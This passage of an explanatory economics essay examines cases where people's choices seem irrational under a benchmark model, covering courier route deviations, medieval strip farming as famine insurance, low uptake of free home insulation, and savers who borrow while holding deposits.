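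The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Nobody drove the computed routes, so their times are only predictions, and a program that picks the lowest prediction tends to pick one that is too low. Suppose two routes both actually take 60 minutes, but the model predicts 50 for one and 70 for the other. The program recommends the first, and a courier who takes the second appears to take 40% longer. The distances also come from a map for cars, which may leave out shortcuts that a scooter or a person on foot could use. Routes are split only at breaks of two hours or more, so an hour's lunch would count as slow delivery.

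Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also don't know what route, if any, the couriers saw on their screens. Yu (2025), in a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, compared couriers' routes with their system's suggestions and found that deviations were common but most couriers stayed close to the suggested path. Li and Phillips also knew the planned order in their study of a large soft-drink company's deliveries in Mexico and the United States. Drivers there were more likely to leave the plan, and to add distance, on routes with more customers. That fits the Shanghai finding that people do worse as the problem grows, but a driver with many customers also has more chances to know something the plan leaves out.

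### Using what drivers do

A company can use actual travel times to correct its planner's estimates without deciding whether the driver or the planner was right. *When to Match* (2026) describes a model that learns the gap between planned and actual delivery times from past trips. Shortest-tour estimates tend to be too low for large batches of orders in heavy traffic, and may be too high for small batches, where drivers can use familiar shortcuts. A company could use the model to promise more accurate arrival times, but it would not learn whether a different route would have been quicker.

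Another approach is to have a language model review computed routes for practical problems before a driver sees them. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) applies this to deliveries in India and leaves testing with real-time operational data to future work.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul propose two remedies. The first is to show couriers only two or three good choices for the next stop, which would leave them some control but rule out the worst decisions. The vending-machine company did something similar when it limited its workers to two cuts. The second is to penalise long hops when computing the route, so that couriers are more willing to follow it.

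The second remedy could save time even if it builds a mistake into the software. If the fastest route takes 100 minutes but couriers abandon it and take 150, a 115-minute route that they will follow is an improvement. Dieter and colleagues argue similarly for staying close to the routes drivers prefer, but acknowledge that, without data, they can only speculate that drivers would comply more. If drivers didn't, the company would have made the planned route 15 minutes longer without any benefit.

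## Farmers who scattered their land in small strips

Economic historians have argued since the 1970s about whether medieval European farmers who scattered their land in small strips were giving up part of every harvest to guard against famine. A farmer who makes this trade may not benefit for ten years or more, and an observer who leaves before then sees only the smaller harvests.

In the *open-field system*, which was common in Europe for more than 500 years, most of a village's farmland lay in a few very large fields. The village decided together what to sow in each field and when to let animals graze there. Each field contained many narrow strips, and one family's strips lay all over the village. In Scania, in southern Sweden, a typical farm on the plains had 50 to 100 of them, according to Nyström (2018), in *Scattered land, scattered risks?*

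Reformers thought the waste was obvious. Farmers lost time carrying their tools from strip to strip. Weeds spread from a lazy neighbour's land, animals caught diseases on the shared pasture, and nobody could change crops without the village's consent. *The Enclosure of Open Fields* (McCloskey, 1972) describes how, between 1700 and about 1850, England replaced the open fields with compact private farms, a change called *enclosure*. Enclosure took some 5,000 acts of Parliament and at least as many private agreements.

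McCloskey later estimated that scattered land yielded about 10% less than consolidated land. If we judge farming families only by their average harvest, they wasted about a tenth of their potential output for centuries.

McCloskey doubted that farmers would have scattered their land without getting something in return. Earlier historians had suggested that villagers divided the land into strips to give everyone a fair share of good and bad soil. That might explain how the strips began, but not why they lasted, because neighbours could later have swapped strips until each had a compact farm, refusing any swap that left them worse off. Villagers did exchange land from an early date. If the strips still stayed scattered, they presumably provided something that villagers could not easily buy, which McCloskey proposed was insurance.

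### How scattering could prevent starvation

Bad weather doesn't damage all land equally. Heavy rain can drown the crop in a hollow and spare the ridge above it, while a drought may do the reverse. Suppose the hollow and the ridge each fail in one year out of ten, independently. A family with all its land in the hollow loses its whole harvest in 10% of years. A family with half its land in each place loses everything in 1% of years and half its harvest in another 18%. Both families have the same average harvest, but if half a harvest is just enough to live on, the second is far less likely to starve.

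In practice, scattering also lowered average output, so McCloskey needed to explain why families accepted it. She assumed that they followed a rule called *safety first*, under which a family picks the holding with the lowest chance of output falling below the level of disaster. The family will accept any loss of average output if the holding lowers this chance.

*Corn at Interest* (McCloskey and Nash, 1984) gives McCloskey's figures for a scattered holding. The average harvest is 100, and a harvest of 50 means starvation. Harvests follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 35. A harvest of 50 is therefore 50/35, or 1.43, standard deviations below the average, and the chance of a harvest of 50 or less is 7.7%. McCloskey's published figure is 7.5%.

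A consolidated holding averages about 110. Nyström reports that McCloskey put its risk of disaster at 10.8%, which places the disaster level 1.24 standard deviations below the average. That gap is 60, so the standard deviation is about 60/1.24, or 48.5. The consolidated farm therefore produces more in most years but has a disaster about every nine years, compared with every 13 for the scattered farm. Chronicles suggest that famines came every 10 to 15 years.

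Someone who watched the two farms for ten years would struggle to see the benefit. If each year's harvest is independent of the last, the scattered farm has a 45% chance of getting through the decade without a disaster, compared with 32% for the consolidated farm. In many decades the only visible difference would be that the scattered farm produced less.

### Whether the insurance was worth its price

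On McCloskey's published figures, scattering prevents about one disaster every 30 years. Over that time the family gives up ten units a year, or 300 in all, which is three average harvests. A family that follows a safety-first rule accepts this loss willingly, but one that also cares about how much it eats in the other years might not.

Bekar (2001), in *Scattering as insurance*, tested how much the model's predictions depend on these assumptions. McCloskey had used a small part of the surviving harvest records from the estates of the Bishop of Winchester. When Bekar used the full set, the model predicted more often that peasants would consolidate their land. Bekar also argued that disaster began at a harvest of about 60, and found that the case for scattering weakens as this level rises, for the reason the bell curves above illustrate.

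| Harvest that counts as a disaster | Risk on the scattered farm | Risk on the consolidated farm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 10.8% |
| 60 | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| 70 | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 80 | 28.4% | 26.8% |

Scattering is most effective at preventing the very worst harvests. For milder shortages, the scattered farm's lower average harvest offsets more of the benefit of its narrower spread. If a shortage is defined as a harvest below about 74, or below any higher level, the scattered farm is more likely to suffer one.

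Bekar then replaced safety first with a more ordinary kind of caution, where peasants weigh the size of the average harvest against its variability. Under this assumption, even very cautious peasants would almost never have scattered their land, because it reduced the average harvest too much for the protection it gave. This objection is more damaging than the one about the disaster level, because under safety first a family would give up half its average harvest to reduce its risk of disaster from 10.8% to 10.7%, and it is hard to believe that anyone behaved like that.

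McCloskey may also have overestimated how much yields varied between strips in the same village. She had no harvest records for separate strips, so she used yields from 1335 to 1349 on 40 *demesnes*, the farms that lords ran on their own account. She assumed that strips within a village differed from one another as much as whole demesnes did, but neighbouring strips share most of their weather.

McCloskey's result depends heavily on how closely the harvests of different plots rise and fall together. Suppose a family spreads its land over 20 equal plots, and a compact farm's harvest varies as much as that of any one plot. McCloskey's figures then imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the harvests of any two plots, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. If the correlation were 0.9, scattering would reduce the spread only to about 42. The family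 would give up a tenth of its harvest and raise its risk of disaster from the consolidated farm's 10.8% to 11.7%.

Cull, Hoffman and Hughson (1992), in *New Evidence for an Old Controversy*, used grain output from individual plots in the French villages of Onnaing and Quarouble between 1701 and 1790, along with prices and wages, to work out what each plot earned. They looked for the combination of plots with the steadiest income for a given average income. They found that scattering provided relatively little insurance. Most of the reduction in risk came from growing different crops, which the three-field system already required. To get that benefit, a family needed land in each of the fields, but not dozens of strips.

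### Grain stores and helpful neighbours

Scattering land made sense as insurance only if farmers had no cheaper way to protect themselves against a bad harvest. The obvious alternative was to store grain from good years, but McCloskey and Nash found that medieval farms stored very little. The accounts of Crawley, a manor in Hampshire, cover wheat for 170 of the years between 1208 and 1448 and record grain left over from an earlier harvest only nine times. Storage was also expensive. In the months after a harvest, wheat prices rose by an average of 2.4% a month, or about 32% a year, which McCloskey and Nash take as the cost of the barn, spoilage and interest on the money tied up in the grain.

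Yet on McCloskey's own figures, storage looks like a better choice than scattering. A consolidated farm with ten units in reserve can survive a harvest of 40, so its risk of disaster in a single year falls from 10.8% to 7.4%, about the same as the scattered farm's. At 32% a year, the reserve costs a little over three units annually, while scattering costs ten. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of storage, since a second bad year could come before the family had refilled the barn, and poor families may never have had ten units to spare. But if they could have stored grain and didn't, they probably feared disaster less than safety first assumes.

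The economist Miles Kimball used McCloskey's harvest figures to model farmers who help their neighbours because they expect help in return. In normal times, this arrangement would have insured them much more cheaply than scattering did, but it could not have made them share fully in very bad years.

Richardson (2005), in *The Prudent Village*, showed that English villages had such arrangements. Many had *fraternities*, associations that prayed for dead members and helped living ones. In one founded in 1310 at Kyllyngholm in Lincolnshire, every member owed a halfpenny to anyone who lost a valuable animal or whose house burned down. Of 234 rural fraternities with surviving returns from a royal census in 1388, 63 described helping members or the poor. Richardson thinks the real share was higher, because many returns are fragments and a fraternity that admitted to having money risked being taxed.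 Weekly payments averaged five and a half pence, enough to feed a family but not much more. Manorial courts also enforced customary rules that moved resources to villagers who had suffered bad luck.

This is good evidence that scattering was not the only insurance available, but weaker evidence that fraternities could have replaced it. Only 34 of the 234 returns record a promise of help specifically to members. Fraternities typically had many prosperous members and few without land. Much of the evidence also dates from after the Black Death, whereas the strips are older. Mutual aid fails when the whole village has a bad harvest, because nobody has much to give. But scattering has the same weakness, so a fraternity would have covered much the same losses without anyone losing a tenth of the crop.

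Bekar and Reed (2009), in *Risk, Asset Markets and Inequality*, argue that between the eleventh and fourteenth centuries English peasants coped with shocks to their income partly by trading small parcels of land. Holding land in strips may have made this easier, since a family could sell one without breaking up a compact field. This benefit would come from the strips being small and would not require them to be far apart.

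### What happened to harvests in southern Sweden

All these arguments lacked a direct comparison between scattered and consolidated farms. Nyström found one in Swedish church records. In most of Scania the vicar's income included one thirtieth of each farm's actual harvest, and he or his agent typically went round the fields taking every thirtieth sheaf. The records cover more than 45,000 harvests on over 1,700 farms, from a period when the province had several kinds of farm at once.

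Nyström counted a harvest as a disaster if it was at least 30% below the farm's average for the four years before and the four after. He compared the traditional open fields with solitary forest farms, which had always been compact, and with farms that had gone through enclosure. He also looked at reformed open fields, where surveyors had given each family fewer, larger strips.

| Compared with open fields | Years | Risk of disaster on open fields | Risk on the other farms |
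|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary farms | 1798–1832 | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Reformed open fields | 1772–1841 | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Enclosed farms | 1810–1846 | 6.6% | 7.2% |

Scattering reduced the risk of disaster only slightly. It spared a farmer one disaster every 250 years compared with a solitary farm, and one every 167 years compared with an enclosed farm.

Nyström counted milder harvest failures as disasters than McCloskey did, which puts her theory at a disadvantage. Farmers had to keep roughly 10% to 25% of the harvest as seed, so a 30% fall left them with 60% to 67% of their usual food, whereas McCloskey set the limit at 50%. Even at those milder levels, her theory predicts too large a reduction in disasters. Her spreads would imply 24% to 31% fewer disasters on scattered land if measured against each farm's own average, as Nyström's were, but he found only 7% to 9% fewer than on solitary and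 enclosed farms.

Measuring each farm against its own average also ignores the output lost by scattering. If consolidated land produced 10% more, as McCloskey believed, a farmer there could suffer a larger percentage fall and still have enough to eat. Nyström concludes that enclosed farmers would then have faced no greater risk of disaster than farmers with scattered strips. McCloskey's two main claims, that scattering reduced output and that it protected people, are inconsistent in his data.

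Most of the disasters came in nine years when harvests were very bad across the whole province. Having land in several parts of a village helped little in those years. Between 1810 and 1841, when all three kinds of farm existed side by side, Scania had three such harvests: two in the drought years of 1811 and 1826, and one after the cold spring of 1837.

| Farms suffering a disaster, 1810–1841 | In an ordinary year | In the three bad years |
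|---|---|---|
| Open fields | 2.8% | 46.8% |
| Reformed open fields | 3.6% | 56.4% |
| Enclosed farms | 4.3% | 36.8% |

In ordinary years, scattering reduced risk as McCloskey predicted, and by more than she estimated, since the risk on enclosed farms was over 50% higher than on open fields. In bad years, the enclosed farms did best. The published version of the study, Nyström (2019), *Scattered Land, Scattered Risks?*, likewise reports that scattering protected people from small local failures but was less effective against the regional ones that threatened them most.

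Someone who recorded only the 14 harvests between the two droughts would probably have concluded that the strips protected effectively against disaster. A short study can therefore lead researchers to overrate a safety measure as well as to miss its benefit. McCloskey's harvest data covered 15 years and began two decades after the famine of 1315–16, which she and Nash call the worst in European history.

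The enclosed farms did better in all three bad years, but three years is a small sample. Their owners lived close to their crops and could rescue them quickly. They had also begun to drain their land and use new crop rotations, so some of their advantage may have come from better methods rather than the layout of their fields. The solitary farms had not modernised in this way, which makes them a fairer comparison with the Middle Ages, and their risk was only slightly higher than that of the open fields. The tithe records may also make scattering look safer than it was. A vicar could check a compact farm more easily, so his records are more likely to understate how much harvests varied in the open fields.

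### Other reasons for the strips

The historian Stefano Fenoaltea thought that scattering helped families organise their work. Grain on a sunny slope ripens earlier than grain in a damp hollow, and it must be harvested within a few days of ripening. A family with a single block of land would have too much to do one week and too little the next. With strips in different places, it could harvest them one at a time without hiring help. On this account, the strips may have raised output, and the reformers miscalculated because they left out the cost of labour at the busiest time of the year.

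A later paper, *An International Perspective On Land Scattering* (1982), gives this idea some support by comparing 35 countries around 1960. Scattering was linked to short growing seasons and difficulty hiring workers at critical times, and there was little evidence that risk, inheritance or a wish for equality explained it. But comparing whole countries is a crude way to study how families arrange their fields, and a short growing season also makes farming riskier.

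Nyström is sceptical of both Fenoaltea's and McCloskey's explanations because they need land that varies a good deal within a village, yet people also divided flat, uniform plains into strips. He prefers Carl Dahlman's theory that the real benefit lay in shared grazing. One large herd on one large pasture needs fewer herders and far less fencing than many small herds on separate pastures. A farmer with a compact block might be tempted to fence it off and leave the arrangement, but this would be very hard to do with 50 strips scattered among his neighbours' land. On this theory, the strips helped to enforce shared grazing, which benefited everyone.

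The way Swedish landowners changed the system fits this explanation better than insurance. From 1783 the law favoured breaking up the open fields completely, but few landowners did so at first. They generally kept the common grazing, fences and crop rotation but greatly reduced the number of strips. In the village of Lilla Harrie, for example, the reform of 1780 had left each farm with two to four strips in a field instead of 10 to 12. Landowners seem to have valued the shared pasture more than the scattering, although tenants, who would have gone hungry in a bad year, may have had little say.

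Insurance could not have justified so many strips in any case. If harvests on different plots have a correlation of 0.6, as McCloskey's figures require, dividing a farm into three plots reduces the spread of its harvests by 14%, ten plots reduce it by 20%, and 30 plots by only 22%. Nyström admits that nobody has a well-supported explanation for such extreme scattering. It may have come from how villagers cleared new land or divided it among heirs. By the eighteenth century farmers had little power to change it, which weakens McCloskey's argument that villagers would have swapped strips to end the scattering if it were useless.

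She has continued to defend the theory. In *The Prudent Peasant* (McCloskey, 1991) she offered new evidence that avoiding risk was the key to the open fields, and wrote that peasants were "not perhaps rational in every detail; but they were prudent". The later Swedish results support her claim that scattered strips protected families against local crop failures, but not that this protection was worth losing a tenth of every harvest. The loss may have been smaller, as the economic historian Robert Allen's work suggests in challenging the reformers' view that open fields were backward, or the strips may have made up for it by making harvesting easier and grazing cheaper. Treating insurance as the strips' only benefit could therefore lead a person, or a program that infers preferences from behavior, to greatly overestimate how much these families feared famine.

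## Households that turn down free insulation

The open fields are less puzzling if scattering cost less than McCloskey thought. Home insulation presents a similar puzzle, but here researchers can check the benchmark model against people's energy bills.

Engineers calculate that insulating an attic or sealing draughts will often save a household more than it costs, yet many households do neither. Economists call the difference between the investments that look profitable and the ones people make the *energy efficiency gap*. In many explanations, the household is making a mistake. People may be unaware of the savings, pay little attention to their bills, care too much about money today, or have a status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. In other explanations, the problem is the market, since some people can't borrow the money, and a landlord gains little from insulating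 a home if the tenant pays for the heating. Insulation may also save less than engineers calculate.

### A free offer in Michigan

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested the engineers' projected savings for the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home energy-efficiency programme in the United States. Since 1976 it has improved the homes of more than seven million low-income households for free. An auditor inspects the house and enters the details into software that projects how much each improvement would save. The programme pays only for improvements whose projected savings at least equal their cost. In Michigan these were most often attic insulation and draught sealing, and about a third of homes got a new furnace.

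The researchers could not deny the service to eligible families, so they randomly chose about a quarter of some 30,000 households and encouraged them to apply. Their staff made almost 7,000 home visits, more than 9,000 personal phone calls and 23,500 automated calls. They also held 2,720 follow-up appointments to help people gather documents and fill in forms, and they drove some applicants to the agency's office.

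Among households the researchers did not encourage, 2% applied and fewer than 1% had the work done. Among those they encouraged, 15% applied and about 6% had it done. The campaign cost about $1,050 for each home that received the work. The cost per additional home was somewhat higher, because about 15% of those households would have had the work done anyway.

To measure the savings, Fowlie and colleagues compared the energy use of all households in both groups, including those that never applied. Suppose the encouraged group uses 1% less energy than the other. If the campaign led an extra 5% of households to have the work done and changed nobody else's energy use, those households must have cut their own use by an average of 20%. This method avoids comparing families who applied with families who didn't, since the two may differ in other ways.

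The actual estimate was also about 20%, with a standard error of eight percentage points, so the true figure could well be 10% or 30%. A second method, which compared applicants who had received the work with those who hadn't, gave 8% to 10%. Even the higher estimate was far below the software's projections.

| Average savings per home | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
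| Energy bills per year | $653 | $232 |
| Value over the life of the improvements | $9,810 | $2,349 |

The work cost an average of $4,585, about twice the value of the measured savings. The projected and measured lifetime savings are not quite comparable, because the projection uses a discount rate of 3% a year and the measured figure uses 6%. At 3%, the measured savings are worth $2,920, still less than a third of the projection. Even without discounting, savings of $232 a year over the improvements' average life of 16 years total $3,712, which is less than the work cost.

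The working paper, *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2015), also found that the work cost about twice what it saved, but some of its other figures differ from the journal article's. Projected savings were roughly 2.5 times measured savings in the working paper and more than three times in the article. The average annual return to society, which includes the benefit of lower emissions, was −9.5% in the working paper and −7.8% in the article.

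### Why the savings fell short

Families might have taken the missing savings as warmer homes instead of lower bills, which economists call the *rebound effect*. To check, surveyors took thermometer readings in 688 homes on cold days in March and April 2013. About half had received the work at least a year earlier. Those homes were about 0.65°F warmer than the others, a difference that could easily be chance and vanishes when the researchers drop the most extreme readings. Families in the improved homes also set their thermostats about 0.6°F lower.

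Heating an improved home by one more degree cost about $1.67 a month, so an extra 0.65 degrees would add about $6.50 to the bills over a six-month winter. The measured savings fell about $420 a year short of the projection, so extra warmth explains very little of the difference. Staff tried to reach 6,400 households for the survey, and the ones who let them in may not be typical. The survey also doesn't capture the comfort of a less draughty room at the same temperature.

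Fowlie and colleagues think the most likely cause of the shortfall is the auditors' software, which overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%. A model that overestimates a home's gas use will usually overestimate what insulation can save too. But this error can't explain the whole shortfall. If savings are proportional to use, correcting it would lower the projection from 56 million thermal units to about 45, but the homes actually saved 17.

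In *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (2021), Christensen, Francisco and colleagues looked for the other causes in more than 9,800 Illinois homes in the same federal programme. They trained a machine-learning model on energy bills from before the work, used it to predict what each home would have consumed without the improvements, and compared the predictions with the later bills. The engineers' software had projected savings of 29%, but the homes saved about 15%.

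Errors in the projections, mainly for wall insulation, accounted for up to 41% of the shortfall in energy savings. The shortfall would shrink by up to 43% if every contractor performed as well as the top 5%. Warmer homes explained about 6%. These shares are upper limits and can overlap, so they can't be summed to explain the whole shortfall. Results varied widely between homes, and in about 42% of them the energy savings were worth more than the work cost.

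### Whether Michigan was unusual

The Department of Energy, which funds the programme, replied to the working paper in *Getting It Right* (2015), arguing that the Michigan homes were a poor guide to the rest of the country. Most had gas heating, and their energy bills averaged $1,175 a year, compared with $1,863 for the single-family homes in a national evaluation. The study also took place while a stimulus law was rapidly expanding the programme, which raised costs, and those costs included safety repairs, such as fixing faulty wiring, that are not expected to save energy. For the years just before the stimulus, the department reports national energy savings worth 1.4 times their cost.

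Some of these corrections can be applied to Michigan. On the department's figures, removing the safety work lowers the average cost to $3,894. Allowing for rising energy prices raises the value of the savings by about 10%, from $2,949 to $3,244. The savings then cover 83% of the cost, which is much more than half but still a loss.

The department also says that the benefits are about four times the costs once health and safety are included. Fowlie and colleagues object that nearly $5,000 of the benefit per home comes from avoided deaths, which the department's evaluators estimated from a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. They are right that this is weak evidence for such a large number. But a smaller health benefit could be real, in which case a benchmark that counts only energy omits a reason to accept the work.

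More recent results from Wisconsin resemble Michigan's. Using billing records, Sharer, Lick and Hoody (2025) estimate in *Assessment of Energy and Cost Savings for Homes Treated* that the programme there saves a home about $325 in the first year. Lifetime savings are worth about 70% of the full cost, or about 100% of the cost excluding health and safety work. Homes that had used the most gas saved about 23% of it, while those that had used the least saved none. A projection that is right on average could therefore be badly wrong for a household that barely heats its home.

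The shortfall also extends beyond poor households. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2017) reports a field experiment with 100,000 households in a programme with no income limit, where measured gas savings were only 29% of the projection. *Impact of Residential Retrofits on Gas and Electricity Consumption in France* (2026) also reports savings below engineering expectations, and cites evaluations of nearly 140,000 households that found average savings of about 7%.

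British data fit engineering predictions better. *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025) estimates that insulating a home's outside walls cuts its gas use by about 19% on average. Among households that spend a small share of their income on energy, the savings matched the predictions. Households that struggle with their bills may have used more of the benefit to keep their homes warmer, in which case the rebound effect matters more in Britain than it did in Michigan.

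A review of 17 evaluations from the past five decades, summarised by Georgia Tech (2026), finds that programmes like this one consistently reduce the burden of energy bills, but that many of the earlier evaluations had biased comparison groups. The Michigan experiment is therefore more valuable than its small area would suggest, because it randomised which households received the encouragement.

### Whether the households knew

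If the Michigan families had been asked to pay the $4,585 themselves, the benchmark's error would have led to the wrong advice. The projected figures show a net gain of $5,225 per household, but the measured figures show a net loss of $2,236, so households would on average have been better off keeping their money.

But the work was free, and a family that accepted it could still expect to save $2,349, so the disappointing savings don't explain why so few families took the offer. The experiment shows that the benchmark model overstated the gain, but not that households refused because they knew this.

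Households may have turned down the insulation to avoid the trouble involved. Applicants had to provide utility bills, proof of earnings, social security cards for everyone in the home and the deed to the house. They then had to go through an audit and construction work. Economists call this kind of burden a *hassle cost*, and the software left it out because it counted only labour and materials. The campaign's staff helped with the forms, but households still had to deal with the builders. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015) suggest in *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?* that for most households the remaining costs may have exceeded the benefits they expected.

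Also, only about 40% of applicants had the work done during the study. Some were ineligible, some gave up and others were still waiting. Suppose a homeowner would pay $300 to avoid the paperwork and $1,700 to avoid having auditors and builders in her house.

| | With projected savings | With measured savings |
|---|---|---|
| Savings if the work is done | $9,810 | $2,349 |
| Disruption if the work is done | −$1,700 | −$1,700 |
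| Net gain if the work is done | $8,110 | $649 |
| Net gain after allowing for a 40% chance | $3,244 | $260 |
| Paperwork | −$300 | −$300 |
| Expected gain from applying | $2,944 | −$40 |

Refusing looks absurd if we use the projected savings, but it is very slightly the better choice if we use the measured ones. That result depends on how much she would pay to avoid the disruption, which nobody has measured. If she would pay only $1,000, applying is worth $240 to her and refusing is a mistake.

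Lack of information can't fully explain why households turn down free insulation, because staff spoke in person with almost two-thirds of the encouraged households, and fewer than a quarter of those applied. Allcott and Greenstone also found no evidence in their experiment of the informational or behavioural failures that economists usually blame for low participation.

Some evidence suggests families had a rough idea of what they stood to gain. Those who took part without encouragement lived in homes with higher projected savings, 64 million thermal units a year compared with 55 in the encouraged group. The measured savings don't support this. If the families with the most to gain had come forward by themselves, the extra families the campaign brought in should have saved less than the average participant, but the estimates suggest they saved about twice as much. Fowlie and colleagues suspect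 errors in the programme's records explain that difference, so it is not good evidence either way.

The reasons people give have little to do with the size of the savings. Johnson, Ruper and colleagues interviewed 13 contractors about why eligible customers drop out of a free statewide weatherization programme (*It's a Knock Out*, 2026).

Seven contractors said customers doubted that the offer was genuine, six said customers didn't want strangers in their homes, and six said customers were too busy for an audit. None said customers suspected that insulation would save less than promised. The contractors were describing other people's motives, but their accounts fit hassle and distrust better than a sound judgment that the insulation would save little.

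Distrust can also protect people from faulty work, a risk that the projections omit. The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025) reports that British officials believe 98% of the homes that received external wall insulation under two recent schemes (22,000 to 23,000 homes) have major faults, and 6% present an immediate risk to health or safety. EDRC's *Why privatised delivery models cannot deliver quality retrofit* (2025) lists leaks and mould among the consequences.

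A household that turned those installers away was probably right to do so. It may have refused because it had seen the mould in a neighbour's house, a problem the projections left out. But a household that refuses anything free was right only by luck, and would also turn down a sound job that would save it $2,349.

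## Savers who borrow at interest while holding enough savings

Some members of credit cooperatives in Cameroon borrowed at interest even though they had enough savings in the same cooperative to cover the whole loan. Baland, Guirkinger and Mali (2011), in *Pretending to Be Poor*, found that this was true of 19% of the loans they observed. These borrowers paid about 24% a year in net interest.

In the benchmark model, a member with 400,000 CFA francs in savings who needs 200,000 can either withdraw it or borrow it. Her savings minus her debt come to 200,000 either way, but borrowing costs her 48,000 francs a year in interest.

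In interviews, members said they borrowed so that people would think they were poor and not ask them for financial help. Such requests from friends and relatives are common, and a person known to have savings can't easily refuse them.

### When pretending is worth the interest

Economists call a costly action a *signal* if it changes what other people believe about something they can't see. Baland and colleagues built a signalling model to find the conditions under which members would keep borrowing for this reason. In such a model, relatives know about the loan but not the savings. Most people who borrow at these rates need the money, so a relative who hears of a loan concludes that the borrower is probably short of cash and asks someone else for help. A member with savings can avoid such requests by taking out the same loan.

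Borrowing to appear short of money works only while few borrowers have savings. Suppose a man is embarrassed to ask for money, and will ask his sister, who has a loan, only if he thinks there is at least a 25% chance that she has savings. He won't ask if 19 of every 100 borrowers have savings, but he will if more savers start borrowing and the number rises to 30.

The loan also has to save her more than it costs. Suppose the member with 400,000 francs wants to spend 200,000 on a new roof. Her brother may ask for 150,000 during the year, and she would feel obliged to give it. The chance that he asks is 50% if he sees a new roof and no debt, but 10% if he knows she borrowed for the roof.

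| Over one year (CFA francs) | Pays from savings | Borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Savings after buying the roof | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Debt | 0 | 200,000 |
| Net interest | 48,000 less than borrowing (0) | 48,000 |
| Expected gift to her brother | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| Interest plus expected gift | 75,000 | 63,000 |

Borrowing leaves her 12,000 francs better off on average. It is worth the interest if it reduces the chance of the request by more than 32 percentage points, because 32% of 150,000 is 48,000.

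The calculation changes if she would happily give her brother 50,000 francs and would resent giving only the other 100,000. The loan then saves her an expected 40,000 francs of unwelcome giving, which is less than the interest, so she should pay for the roof from her savings.

### Other reasons to hold both

Another possible explanation is the cooperatives' borrowing limit. According to Baland and colleagues, a member can borrow no more than three to five times her savings. With a limit of three times, the woman with the new roof could borrow another 1,000,000 francs if she had paid for the roof with a loan, but only 600,000 if she had used her savings. She may be paying interest to keep the extra credit available for an emergency. She might also want to build a record as a reliable borrower.

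Some savers may also borrow for self-discipline. Someone who knows she would never rebuild her savings may prefer a loan, because the lender will make her repay it. An earlier version of the Cameroon paper ruled out both credit ratings and this kind of self-control problem, but according to the published abstract, traditional explanations may account for part of the behaviour. Marc Bellemare, an economist who discussed the paper on his blog, found the interviews convincing, but added that without an experiment, nobody could rule out *mental accounting*, the habit of treating money as separate pots that shouldn't be mixed.

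People may also like both loans and savings plans because each provides a lump sum. In a field experiment in rural Pakistan, Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues randomly offered people either a savings contract or a loan contract (*Two Sides of the Same Rupee?*). About 65% accepted, and the results suggested that people welcomed both contracts for this reason. Someone who sees loans and savings this way could easily end up with both at once, even if she gave no thought to her relatives.

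Records from Bangladesh allow a partial test of whether savers borrow because they need to keep cash available. SafeSave, a microfinance institution in the slums of Dhaka, charges 3% a month on loans and pays 0.5% on savings. Laureti (2013), in *What Use for Flexible Microsavings?*, followed 16,076 of its clients from 2004 to 2012 and found that 9,511 (59%) borrowed and held savings at the same time. Borrowers must keep savings worth a third of their loan, so she counted only savings above that level as available for repayment.

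The 59% probably makes the habit look more costly than it was. Laureti gives the same figure of 9,511 for everyone who borrowed at all, so the 59% seems to include people with very little to spare. On average, borrowers could have used 672 taka of their savings to reduce their debt, saving about 17 taka (21 US cents) a month. *Why Do Poor People Co-Hold Debt and Liquid Savings?* (Laureti, 2018), a later article, puts the savings that could have reduced debt at 32% of the debt of those who held both.

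Laureti found that women with regular wages, many of them garment workers, had more savings that they could have used to repay loans than any other group. If clients kept savings for emergencies, the people with the least predictable incomes should have kept the most. People in Dhaka's working-class neighbourhoods know roughly what a garment factory pays, so these women find it hard to hide their income. A woman with a loan can truthfully say that she needs her wages to repay it, and still add to her savings. Unlike the Cameroonian signal, this excuse could work even if her relatives suspected that she had savings.

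Laureti's result is evidence against the need for ready cash as an explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. SafeSave's clients had to repay a loan in full before taking another, so savings used to reduce a debt were hard to get back in an emergency. The result also doesn't show whether the motive was pressure from relatives or a wish for self-discipline, which women with regular wages may also have. But SafeSave's loans had no fixed instalments, so they were poorly suited to anyone who wanted to be forced to repay. Laureti also thinks some women were protecting their wages from their husbands, which is a different problem from requests by the wider family.

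Lim and Visaria (2020) found that some domestic workers in Hong Kong borrowed from moneylenders while holding savings, even though they could lose their jobs if they defaulted. Lim and Visaria could find no financial benefit to this borrowing. That makes a non-financial reason more likely, but the workers may also have been making a mistake.

### Letting chance decide who can see the money

Pressure from relatives is a constraint that bank records don't show, but researchers can test for it by changing what the relatives see. Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, did this with 2,145 people, 1,298 of them women, in 26 villages in western Kenya. Each person privately received either 80 or 180 shillings (about $1 or $2.35) and divided it between savings and a risky investment. A coin toss decided whether the investment paid back five times the stake or nothing,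 so each shilling invested returned 2.5 on average.

Some participants could keep everything secret, while others had to announce to the whole session how much they had invested and whether they had won. Everyone knew that half the participants had received 180 shillings, but nobody announced their savings, so a woman with 180 shillings could pass for someone with 80 by investing no more than 80. Because a lottery decided who had to announce, researchers could attribute a difference in behaviour between the groups to being seen.

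Of the women with 180 shillings, 38% invested 80 or less when their choices were secret. The share was 47% among those who had to announce their results, and 48% in a third group who could pay to avoid the announcement. The average investment fell from 96.3 shillings in secret to 91.3 in public. Since each shilling invested gains 1.5 on average, investing less in public lowered the women's expected payout by an average of 7.5 shillings, or about 2%. The fall in the average investment is small enough to be chance. The rise in the share who invested 80 or less is stronger evidence, and the theory predicts it.

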